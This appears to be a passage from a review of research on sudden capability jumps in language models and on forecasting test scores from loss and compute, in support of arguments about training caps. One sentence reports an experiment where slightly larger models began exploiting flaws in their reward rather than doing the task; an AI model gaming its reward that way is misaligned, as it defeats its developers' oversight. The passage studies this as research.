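The average loss falls regularly, and the part above the floor halves each time the number of learned skills doubles. But when the model learns skill 41, the probability it gives to the right token on text that needs this skill rises from 5 per cent ($e^{-3}$) to 37 per cent ($e^{-1}$). The average loss falls by only 0.0007, which is too little to notice on the loss curve.

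To connect this to scale, Michaud and colleagues suppose that each skill takes up a fixed number of parameters, so a model with ten times as many parameters can hold ten times as many skills. They also suppose that a model must see $r$ examples of a skill before learning it. If skill $k$ helps with a fraction $p_k$ of predictions, the model learns it once the training data reaches $D = r/p_k$ tokens. For example, a skill that helps with one prediction in a million and takes a thousand examples to learn appears at a billion tokens.

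So in this theory an ability can appear abruptly, but at a scale that researchers could calculate from its frequency in the training text. The theory also explains why an ability can appear at a smaller scale in one model family than in another, since different training text changes the frequencies. However, nobody has a list of the skills. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that researchers have to discover the quanta after training, and that the quanta they find often don't match skills a person would recognize.

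Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data with the structure it assumes. Each of the 500 subtasks asked whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. Some subtasks were much more common than others, following a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. As the networks grew from 10 to 500 neurons, the average loss followed a power law, but on each subtask networks failed below roughly a certain size and succeeded above it. This proves the mechanism is possible, but they had designed the data to produce it.

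The results on ordinary text were messier. The researchers measured loss on about 10 million tokens in Pythia models of 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. On some tokens the loss dropped at a single model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They attribute this to most predictions using several skills. That may be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a sum of enough small steps can approximate almost any curve.

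Researchers still use the theory. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) uses it to explain why an architecture that can express more kinds of computation reaches a lower loss. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses it to derive a scaling law for developers running out of text. The argument is that repeating the same text adds no new rare skills.

The largest test on real text is by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. They followed the loss on individual tokens through more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of data. They described the loss on token $i$ with an S-shaped curve,

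$$\ell_i(s) \approx \ell_i^{\text{after}} + \Delta_i\left[1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda_i(s-\tau_i)}}\right],$$

where $s$ is the number of training steps, the amount of data or the size of the model. The curve has one constant for the location of the drop ($\tau_i$), another for its sharpness ($\lambda_i$), and a third for its size ($\Delta_i$). When Wang and colleagues lined the curves up by location, their shapes were very similar. What differed was the location, and the locations roughly followed a power law, with many tokens learned early and ever fewer later on. From these locations and one average shape, they could reconstruct how fast the overall loss fell.

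They also used the result to make a model's loss fall 11 per cent faster, by showing the model more of the passages whose tokens it was about to learn. This is the best evidence so far that steps underlie the smooth curve in realistic pretraining. But an S-shaped curve can be gentle or steep, so a good fit doesn't show how sudden the steps are. Learning a token also isn't the same as learning a task. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) warns that even a jump on a whole task doesn't show that the model has learned one new reusable computation, because several partial improvements could produce the same jump.

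### Tasks that need several skills at once

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* criticizes the quantization model for treating skills as independent, when many tasks depend on combinations of skills. When a task needs several skills, its score can jump later and more sharply. In the numerical example, the data needed to learn skill $k$ grows as $k^2$. Suppose a model can do a task only once it has learned skills 10, 20 and 40. If it learns skill 10 after $D$ tokens, it learns skill 20 after $4D$ and skill 40 after $16D$. Its score on the whole task stays at zero until $16D$ and then jumps. Separate tests of the three skills would have shown progress at $D$ and $4D$.

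The same thing happens in a milder form if the skills improve gradually, because the chances of success multiply as they do for exact match on a long answer. But partial credit can't reveal the gradual progress here, because the skills operate inside the model and the answer may be a single token that is either right or wrong. An examiner has to test the skills separately.

Performance can jump sharply on single tasks even when benchmark scores rise smoothly. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) includes a factor $\gamma^m$ for the chance that a model can combine all $m$ skills that a task requires. But simulated accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute when averaged over tasks of varied difficulty. This may partly explain why scores for thousands of leaderboard models showed no sharp transitions.

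If component skills always came first, they would be warning signs of the full ability. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that skills did appear in this order in saved copies of language models. But a model can have the components without being able to combine them. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) taught small language models separate operations on digits, then asked for two operations together. Accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower when a model did both in one call than when it did them in two, for all 27 pairs on three of the models and 26 of 27 on a fourth. The models easily combined operations they had learned together, though. An evaluator who finds every component skill therefore still can't tell whether the model already has the full ability or is some way from it.

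### Grokking, and what happens during the plateau

In some experiments, a network memorizes its training examples early but starts to get new examples right only much later, and quite suddenly. Researchers call this grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered such a network to find out what it was doing between these two points.

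Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer (a tiny relative of modern language models) to do addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours instead of 12. They used 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 112 for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got all the training sums right. It did badly on the test sums until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them climbed to nearly 100 per cent.

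They found that the finished network adds by rotation. It converts each number into an angle on a circle and combines the angles using trigonometric identities, so that the wrap-around at 113 takes care of itself. To choose an answer $c$ for the sum of $x$ and $y$, it adds up terms of the form

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(x+y-c)\right)$$

for five values of $k$. All five terms reach their maximum together only at the right answer. When the researchers deleted these five frequencies from the output, performance fell to chance, and when they deleted everything else it improved slightly.

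Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they could look for it in earlier copies of the network. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept. Excluded loss is its loss on the training sums when those frequencies are removed. Removing them raises the loss only slightly while the network relies on memory, and raises it more as the network comes to rely on rotation.

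These measures revealed three phases. The network memorized until about pass 1,400. From then until pass 9,400, its ordinary training and test losses barely changed, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the rotation method was gradually taking shape. The test loss plunged only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network discarded its memorized answers. The cause appears to be weight decay, a penalty on large parameter values, since rotation needs smaller values than memorization does. Without weight decay or some similar constraint, the network never grokked.

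The ability therefore grew for 8,000 passes without showing up in any ordinary test. That is encouraging for early warning, but Nanda and colleagues knew which five frequencies to track only because they had analysed the finished network. A developer at pass 5,000 would not have known what to measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, notes that researchers usually derive progress measures from the completed mechanism. Even with these measures, Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

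Grokking also depends on a shortage of training examples. With enough data, the gap between training and test performance disappeared, although both still improved sharply. Baherwani and colleagues point out that a sudden drop in training loss is different from grokking, and that the sudden drop is what occurs when language models learn from ordinary text.

### Induction heads

The best-documented case in language models concerns a mechanism for continuing repeated text. A transformer contains many attention heads, parts that select which earlier tokens to use in predicting the next one. If a text has contained "Dursley" and the first piece of that name appears again, a type of attention head called an induction head raises the probability of the second piece. It depends on another head in an earlier layer, which attaches to each token a record of the token before it. The induction head uses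 these records to find where the current token last appeared and copy what followed.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers through training at Anthropic. They measured how much context improved the models' predictions by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. The difference was less than 0.15 before the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it had risen to roughly 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change produced a visible bump in the overall loss curve, which is rare for a single ability. The change also made some predictions worse. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" has twice come before "Dursley", the models came to assign a lower probability to "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter".

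One-layer models have no earlier layer to supply the records, and they never went through the change. To test whether induction heads were the cause, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that a single head could also use the preceding token. One-layer models then gained the ability, and deeper models gained it sooner. In small models built only from attention heads, removing the induction heads at test time eliminated almost all of the benefit from context. For large models, the evidence is only correlational and comes from as few as 15 saved copies per run.

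The transition was sharp, but it came at about the same number of tokens in models of very different sizes, so someone who had seen it in a small model could have roughly predicted when it would happen in a large one.

Theory can sometimes predict the timing too. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a simplified transformer and found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length. Baherwani and colleagues found a similar dependence on length in an artificial task where each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. Their models learned short rows smoothly. With longer rows, a plateau appeared and lengthened, and at 512 cells no model made any progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged the attention heads toward the right cells, the plateau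 shrank to about 100 steps at any length, because the calculation was easy to learn once the models attended to those cells.

Baherwani and colleagues also tried this on the Pythia language models. They took the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from a copy saved just after an ability appeared and transplanted them into the copy saved just before. This recovered most of the improvement, which suggests that the earlier copy already had nearly everything it needed for the ability, even though it had failed the test.

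### The same model trained two hundred times

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) studied how much chance contributes to jumps in capability with scale. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, they trained hundreds of copies of small models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a model's starting values and the order of its training examples.

In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 copies at each size. At many sizes the scores split into two clusters, because some copies had learned a method that works on longer numbers and others had not. The most common score jumped at a particular size, but the share of copies that scored above 20 per cent rose gradually, and so did the average score of those copies. Scale mostly changed the odds that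 a copy would learn the method.

The odds of learning the method changed abruptly at one point. Models with fewer than three layers never learned it, but some copies with three layers did. Most copies succeeded only at a much larger size. For a dangerous ability, the smaller size is the one that matters, because the ability first becomes possible there. A developer who trains one model per size will probably miss that threshold.

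Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous score, the highest loss on any one token of the correct answer. The two clusters remained, so scoring did not create them.

To get closer to real language models, the researchers took two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, randomized the final layers, and retrained 80 copies of each on a mixture of news and MMLU exam questions. When exam questions made up 10 per cent of the mixture, copies of the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) split into two groups. One group scored close to zero because it didn't give valid answers, and the other scored at least 25 per cent, which is chance level. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored around chance or better. Much of the jump therefore came from learning the exam's format, and retraining the last layers is not the same as training from scratch. The training losses of the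 80 copies formed a single smooth cluster with no sign of the split in exam scores, which is troubling for anyone who wants to infer abilities from the loss.

Bigger models also sometimes did worse. When tested on turning English statements into questions, three-layer models all scored around 70 per cent. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but a few scored zero because they consistently applied the wrong grammatical rule.

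A made-up example shows what this means for forecasts. Suppose that the chance of learning some ability is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent at five successive model sizes, and that a developer trains one model at each. The first success is most likely to come at the middle size, but the chance of that is only about 32 per cent. There is a 37 per cent chance that it comes earlier, and a 32 per cent chance that it comes later or never. Even a developer who knew the odds exactly could not say at which size the ability would first appear. A failed test at one size would also be weak evidence about the next run at that size.

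It is unclear how much luck matters in ordinary pretraining. Baherwani and colleagues found that copies of small Pythia models learned the same task at widely different times. But Wang and colleagues compared three runs of a model and found that a given token's loss dropped at nearly the same time in each. One possible reason for the difference is that Wang and colleagues tested on text similar to the training data, while Zhao and colleagues mostly chose tests that required the model to go beyond it. If so, luck will matter most for the abilities that are hardest to anticipate from the training data.

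### Sudden success in reinforcement learning

All of these results come from training that imitates examples. There is also reason to expect sudden progress in reinforcement learning, because it strengthens whatever distinguishes a model's better attempts from its worse ones, and it has nothing to strengthen until an attempt succeeds.

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied sudden learning with puzzles from an old computer game about sorting robots, rewritten in a programming language they invented so that no model could have seen it. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 742 puzzles of one type. Before training, it solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Rewarding only complete solutions produced no improvement. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, which raised the model's success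 rate slightly above zero. When they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1 per cent for about 450 training steps, then rose sharply until the model solved essentially all of the test puzzles.

The number of successes per step helps explain the shape of the curve. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each, or 768 attempts. At a success rate of 0.01 per cent, the model succeeds once every 13 steps on average. At 1 per cent it succeeds nearly eight times per step, and at 10 per cent, about 77 times. Each success provides a training signal that leads to more successes, so progress speeds up. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves a similar result for training on a mixture of shorter and longer problems. If the longer problems are much harder than the shorter ones, the model gets almost no reward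 on them for a long time and then masters them quickly.

The plateau doesn't reliably lead to a jump. On a harder type of puzzle, partial credit rose a little and stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution. The practice material also mattered. Training first on pattern-recognition puzzles prepared the model for the target puzzles, which also involve patterns, but training on equally difficult number-comparison puzzles did not. At step 300, nobody could have told from the flat success rate whether the model was about to succeed or would never do so. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) tries to tell such problems apart by studying the moment when a model first solves a problem it had always failed.

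In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Its success rate jumped to about 70 per cent around step 200. Along with this jump, the model began to handle some combinations of features that had appeared only separately in its training, such as a moving box with gravity. Its success rate on these rose from almost zero to between 60 and 70 per cent. The model still failed on problems that called for a really new idea.

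None of these jumps required a larger model or more pretraining, so a scaling law for pretraining loss does not predict when they occur.

### From small models to the frontier

These experiments show that some sharp transitions are real, since the researchers could produce them at will, measure them with continuous scores, and in several cases identify the mechanism. The researchers also found hidden progress before some of the jumps. But the models were much smaller than frontier models, which might behave quite differently. The grokking network had one layer, and even the reinforcement-learning model had only 4 billion parameters. Researchers also tend to choose tasks on which they expect a jump, so we can't infer how common jumps are from the number published.

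Larger Pythia models learned simple tasks more reliably than smaller ones, so a frontier model may acquire most simple skills early. But there will always be harder tasks that a frontier model has only middling odds of learning, as small models do with simpler ones. Dangerous tasks may well be among them, as many require a long chain of skills. Unwanted behaviour can also appear suddenly. Nanda and colleagues cite an experiment by Pan and colleagues in which as little as 30 per cent more parameters led a model to start exploiting flaws in its reward instead of doing the task.

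The direct test would require training 200 copies of a frontier model, which nobody can afford. Average benchmark scores can't replace it, because sudden success on a few hard problems hardly changes an average that consists mostly of easier ones. Sun and colleagues recommend that developers separately track the problems that strong models never solve.

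## Forecasting test scores from loss and compute

Developers want to know how well a large model will perform before they pay to train it. Scaling laws forecast only its loss, so developers usually predict the loss from training compute, then convert it into a test score using a curve fitted to smaller models. If this worked for every ability, premise 2 of the argument for a cap would be false, and developers could stop a training run before the model reached a dangerous level of ability.

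### The two-step method

For the first step, developers often use a version of the scaling law that separates model size from data:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. The separation matters because two models can use the same compute and end at different losses. Many developers train fairly small models on far more text than would minimize the loss for their budget, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. The loss in this step can be an average over ordinary text, or it can be the task loss, meaning the loss on the right answers to the test itself.

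The second step needs a curve from loss to score, and researchers mostly use one of two shapes. The first is an exponential,

$$\text{Err}(L) = \varepsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L},$$

where $\text{Err}$ is the share of wrong answers and $\varepsilon$, $k$ and $\gamma$ are constants. As loss falls, the error rate drops faster and faster. The second is a sigmoid, or S-curve:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = b + \frac{a}{1+e^{\,s(L-L_0)}}.$$

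A sigmoid suits most tests better because no score can exceed 100 per cent. Accuracy starts at $b$, the score from guessing, and levels off near $b+a$. The constant $s$ sets how steeply accuracy rises, and $L_0$ is the loss at which it is halfway up. $L_0$ matters most for a cap because it is the loss around which the ability appears.

Unfortunately, $L_0$ is very hard to estimate from models that are still near the bottom of the curve. When $L$ is well above $L_0$, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, and the formula becomes

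$$\text{Acc}(L) \approx b + a\,e^{sL_0}\,e^{-sL}.$$

This has the same form as the exponential. The constants $a$ and $L_0$ appear only in the product $a\,e^{sL_0}$, so we can't tell from weak models' scores whether the curve has a low ceiling and an early midpoint or a high ceiling and a late one.

Even a developer who knows the ceiling has to deal with noise. Suppose, under the same invented scaling law, that the test has four options per question and the true curve's midpoint could be at a loss of either 1.40 or 1.30 (with $s = 15$ in both cases).

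| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Score if the midpoint is 1.40 | Score if the midpoint is 1.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | 2.00 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| $10^{21}$ | 1.80 | 25.2% | 25.0% |
| $10^{22}$ | 1.64 | 27.0% | 25.5% |
| $10^{23}$ | 1.51 | 37.1% | 28.1% |
| $10^{24}$ | 1.41 | 59.7% | 37.1% |

The developer has only the first three rows. On a test of 1,000 questions, luck typically moves a score near 25 per cent by about 1.4 points, which is roughly the gap between the two curves at $10^{22}$ FLOP. So the developer can't tell which curve is right, and the curves give 60 and 37 per cent for the large run. The loss forecast is perfect in this example, so all the uncertainty comes from the second step.

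### Forecasts that came close

The best-known success is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI predicted its final loss on the company's own code from runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, from runs with at most a thousandth of the compute. This forecast skipped the loss step and fitted a power law directly to the success rates:

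$$-\,\mathbb{E}_P\big[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))\big] = \alpha\,C^{-k},$$

where $\mathbb{E}_P$ is the average over a set $P$ of problems. The logarithm is useful because it separates a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts from one that solves it once in 100, although both would usually fail a single attempt.

OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before training ended. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very close, and most of the others were almost as good, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. But the formula covered only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, given enough attempts, so it left out the problems small models never solved, where a new ability would show up. OpenAI also gave Hindsight Neglect as an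 example of a task where performance remained hard to predict. It tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome. Performance got worse as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used the two-step method to forecast its largest Llama 3 model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school-level science questions. Meta fitted the first step to runs of up to $10^{22}$ FLOP and extrapolated to $3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP, which is 3,800 times as much. The forecast was only slightly too low. For the second step, Meta also used scores from its older Llama 2 models, which were much larger than the small runs, so it didn't have to guess the upper part of the sigmoid from the lower part. This approach is sensible for a familiar exam, but it would not work for an ability that no existing model has.

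In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text. They fitted the exponential to small models, using a twentieth of the compute needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and predicted the larger model's average error rate on 17 tasks. For the three collections, the forecasts missed the true error rate by 0.05, 0.14 and 2.94 per cent of its value. Forecasts for single tasks were much worse. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, they missed by 26, 80 and 82 per cent. If the true error rate were 30 per cent, a forecast that missed by 80 per cent would be either 6 or 54 per cent.

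Gadre and colleagues also found that the second step needs larger models than the first. Leaving one 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the second fit raised the error on the 17-task average from 0.05 to 10.64 per cent.

For individual tasks, the best of these results came from *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers predicted the scores of two models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, from a "ladder" of small models with the same design and data. The ladder had 16 models of 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and took less than 1 per cent as much compute as the two large models. The researchers first forecast the task loss, then converted it to accuracy with a sigmoid fitted to about 1,400 saved copies of the small models. On four of eight tasks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, the forecasts for both large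 models were within 2 percentage points of the actual scores. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion-parameter model. Predicting accuracy directly from model size and data gave an average error of more than 30 points.

Bhagia and colleagues could also tell in advance which forecasts were likely to be less reliable. They measured how much the task loss varied across the last ten saved copies of the largest of their small models. Tasks with more variation tended to have larger forecast errors, with a correlation of 0.82 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

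The success of Bhagia and colleagues' forecasts depended on the test format. In the usual multiple-choice format, the model sees all the options and replies with a letter, which models can't do until they have several billion parameters. The small models used to make the forecasts were all below that size. Bhagia and colleagues therefore computed the probability of the full text of each answer separately and counted the most likely one as the model's choice. Small models already scored above chance in that format, so there was a trend to extrapolate. Whether scores on the same questions are predictable can therefore depend on the test format.

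| Forecast | Increase in compute | Error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's loss on code (OpenAI) | at least 10,000 times | very small |
| GPT-4 on a subset of HumanEval (OpenAI) | at least 1,000 times | very small for most groups |
| Largest Llama 3 on ARC Challenge (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | 3,800 times | slightly too low |
| Average of 17 tasks (Gadre and colleagues) | 20 times | 0.05 to 2.94% of the true error rate |
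| Eight separate tasks (Bhagia and colleagues) | 31 and 75 times | 3.8 and 4.2 points on average |

A cap depends on the amount of compute at which an ability appears, and a 4-point error in the predicted score throws that estimate off more where the curve is flatter. With a midpoint of 1.40 in the invented example, the score rises by 23 points between $10^{23}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, so a 4-point error corresponds to a factor of about 1.5 in compute. Between $10^{20}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP, the score rises by only 2 points, so the same error could correspond to a hundredfold difference in compute.

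Forecasts can also extrapolate only so far beyond the compute of the models they are fitted to. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested this in hindsight on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. It fitted scaling laws to subsets of the Pythia models and tried to predict the success rate of the one trained with the most compute, about $2\times10^{22}$ FLOP. The fitted constants were unstable until the subsets included models within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute.

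### A loss at which scores leave chance

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size and however much text they were trained on. On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved.

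Most of the models in the study were small and trained on at most 500 billion tokens, and none of these clearly scored above chance on the four harder tests. With only those models, a forecaster could have fitted good curves to the other eight tests but would have had no trend to fit for these four.

The choice of metric doesn't explain this. Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the models gave to the right option on the two exams, and it began to rise at the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but only to the value a model would get by guessing, with equal probability on all four options.

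If an ability has a threshold $\eta$ in loss, a scaling law converts it into a scale. With a fixed amount of data, and loss following $L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, the ability appears once the number of parameters reaches

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}.$$

Finding $\eta$ is difficult. Du and colleagues learned that it was about 2.2 by training models until their loss fell below it, which developers have to do according to premise 4. They concluded that nobody can predict all of a model's abilities by extrapolating from models with higher loss.

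All four tests had about the same threshold, although they differ in language and format. Du and colleagues suspect that these tests differ from the other eight in difficulty. If tasks of similar difficulty share a threshold, progress on a harmless task could serve as a warning of progress on a dangerous one. But four tests are very little evidence for this, especially since one is a translation of another.

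*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern in small models that learned to recall sequences of numbers. Larger models needed fewer training examples to acquire an ability, but models of different sizes mostly acquired it at about the same loss. That loss differed even between closely related abilities. The models learned to continue a recalled sequence at a loss just over 0.1, but to resume one only at about 0.065. Equal loss also doesn't guarantee equal scores, as the retrained Qwen copies showed.

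### Most single tasks do not follow the curve

Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks in the average they predicted from a set of 46. To avoid measuring noise, they kept the tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points or more above chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, plotted all 46 tasks separately and found that only 18 of them (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell.

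Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups by how scores changed as loss fell. Scores got worse (inverse scaling), changed direction (nonmonotonic scaling), improved but with a lot of scatter (noisy scaling), showed no pattern (trendless scaling), or stayed flat and then rose steeply (breakthrough scaling). Breakthrough scaling most resembles an emergent ability.

The 39 per cent figure may understate how many tasks are predictable for a frontier developer. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores formed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so a task that followed a perfect sigmoid counted as a failure. The models were also small, and a task with no trend below 7 billion parameters may have a clear one above it. The result still shows that a developer can't assume, without checking, that a new task will follow a smooth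 curve, and that the published successes come from tasks that happened to be suitable.

Details of the experiment can change which group a task falls into. Lourie and colleagues compared the 46-task results with a second study, by Magnusson and colleagues, that used some of the same training text and tests. CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, looked trendless in the second study, mainly because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues left out one test because the software had marked wrong answers as right.

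The relationship between loss and test scores also depends on the text used to measure loss. Gadre and colleagues had trained some models on C4 and others on RedPajama, two collections of web text. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on C4, the RedPajama models did better at the same loss on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When they kept the same models and CoQA scores but measured loss on code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models did better at the same loss. A statement such as "this ability appears at a loss of 2.2" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies both the training text and the text used to measure loss.

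### Why wrong answers matter

Multiple-choice tests are the most common benchmarks in this research, and they have a problem of their own. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced it by following single questions through each step of the scoring. The examiner starts with the probability $p$ that the model gives to the right answer among all possible continuations. The next step is to divide by the total probability of the listed options:

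$$p^{\text{choices}}(\text{right}) = \frac{p(\text{right})}{\sum_i p(\text{option}_i)}.$$

Finally, the model gets a point if the right option has the highest share.

Suppose a multiple-choice question has two options. A small model gives the right one a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01, with the rest spread over continuations that aren't on the list. The right option has 67 per cent of the probability given to the two options, so the model's answer is marked correct. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The probability of the right answer has doubled, and the loss on it has fallen by $\ln 2$, but its share is now 44 per cent and the model's answer is marked wrong. This can happen because models learn which answers are plausible as they improve, and some wrong answers are very plausible. To predict the score, a developer therefore has to forecast the probability of each wrong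 option as well as the right one.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much this matters using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, only about 40 per cent of questions met that threshold. Scoring each answer as right or wrong reduced the percentage further. The Brier score didn't help, because it also depends on the wrong options. This complicates the dispute over metrics, since a continuous score can remove the appearance of a jump and still be hard to forecast.

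These correlations are for single questions. A forecast of the whole test can be more accurate than they suggest if the fluctuations on different questions cancel out, and the ladder experiments support this. When Bhagia and colleagues forecast MMLU scores using a task loss based on the right answer alone, the forecasts were off by about 1 per cent of the true score. When the loss also took the wrong options into account, they were off by 18 and 20 per cent.

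The problem also matters little for many dangerous abilities. Breaking into a network doesn't involve choosing from a list of options, so a developer doesn't have to forecast the probability of particular wrong answers. Forecasting performance on such tasks involves the other difficulties, such as long chains of steps and small models that never succeed.

### When the training data changes

Du and colleagues warned that losses from models trained on different text are not directly comparable. Later work suggests that this is the main limit on using loss to measure ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models with the same loss have the same capabilities as long as the pretraining data stays fixed. This held across changes in size, training settings, architecture, and how text is split into tokens. *Small-Scale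 Experiments* checked the result on two versions of the transformer, and all the models fell on a common curve on several easy tests. When the pretraining data differs, models with the same loss can have different capabilities.

In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same architecture, changing only the proportions of web pages, code, mathematics and other text in the training data. At equal compute, the two series got different scores on HellaSwag and on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Public models with the same average loss also differed in their exam scores. Training on more code can make a model better at programming and slightly worse at everything else without changing its average loss.

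Ge and colleagues trained a program to weight each token in a sample of 550 texts by its relevance to a particular ability, rather than treating all tokens equally. They then used a sigmoid function of the weighted loss to predict test scores, with a typical error of about 3 percentage points, even for models trained on a different mixture of data. But the program learned its weights from the scores of more than 50 existing models, so the method requires models that already have the ability in varying degrees.

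Frontier developers often change their training data. Meta attributed Llama 3's improvement over Llama 2 mainly to better and more varied data, along with greater scale. It also found that adding a small amount of data resembling the GSM8K test at the end of training raised its 8-billion-parameter model's score on that test by 24 per cent but hardly affected its 405-billion-parameter model. Scores from small models trained this way would therefore be a misleading guide to how scores grow with scale. A loss threshold measured on one generation of models may likewise not hold for the next.

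*Small-Scale Experiments* found problems in the first step as well. Small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model. The researchers saw no scaling law when they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, but found an accurate one when they tried 256. Even well-tuned laws diverged when extended far beyond the data. Separate fits, each based on 128 runs of models with 4 to 34 million parameters, agreed at those sizes but gave very different values for the floor $E$, which determines the forecast at large enough sizes.

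The paper concludes that a researcher who only wants a better model can still rely on loss, as long as the data stays fixed. Predicting which capabilities a lower loss will bring is much harder.

### Predictors that learn from other training runs

If no single formula fits all tasks, a developer could train a neural network on past runs to predict how scores will change. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, using public records of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. Their predictor, NeuNeu, is a small network with 19.5 million parameters. It uses a model's scores from the first 20 per cent of a run, and the probabilities the model gives to 256,000 separate tokens, to predict the scores for the rest of the run.

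NeuNeu's predictions missed by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for sigmoids fitted to each task, even though Hu and colleagues gave the sigmoids an advantage by supplying the true future loss. The gap was larger on unfamiliar model families, where the sigmoids' errors were about four times as large as on familiar ones. NeuNeu also did well on 13 tasks that the researchers had withheld from its training. Its prediction ranges were meant to contain the true score 80 per cent of the time and did so 77.6 per cent of the time. For a safety decision, such a range may be more useful than a single number, because the developer can use it to see when a forecast is unreliable.

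About 90 per cent of the improvement came from replacing the formula with a network that takes the earlier scores as input, and 10 per cent came from the token probabilities. So past scores on a task predict its future scores better than loss does.

The errors of both methods look small partly because the models' scores didn't vary much. On MMLU, always predicting the average score from the training records would have missed by 3.9 points, compared with 3.6 for the sigmoid and 2.0 for NeuNeu. On BoolQ the figures were 7.0, 6.5 and 5.3. So a fitted curve can have an error of a few points and contain almost no information about the model.

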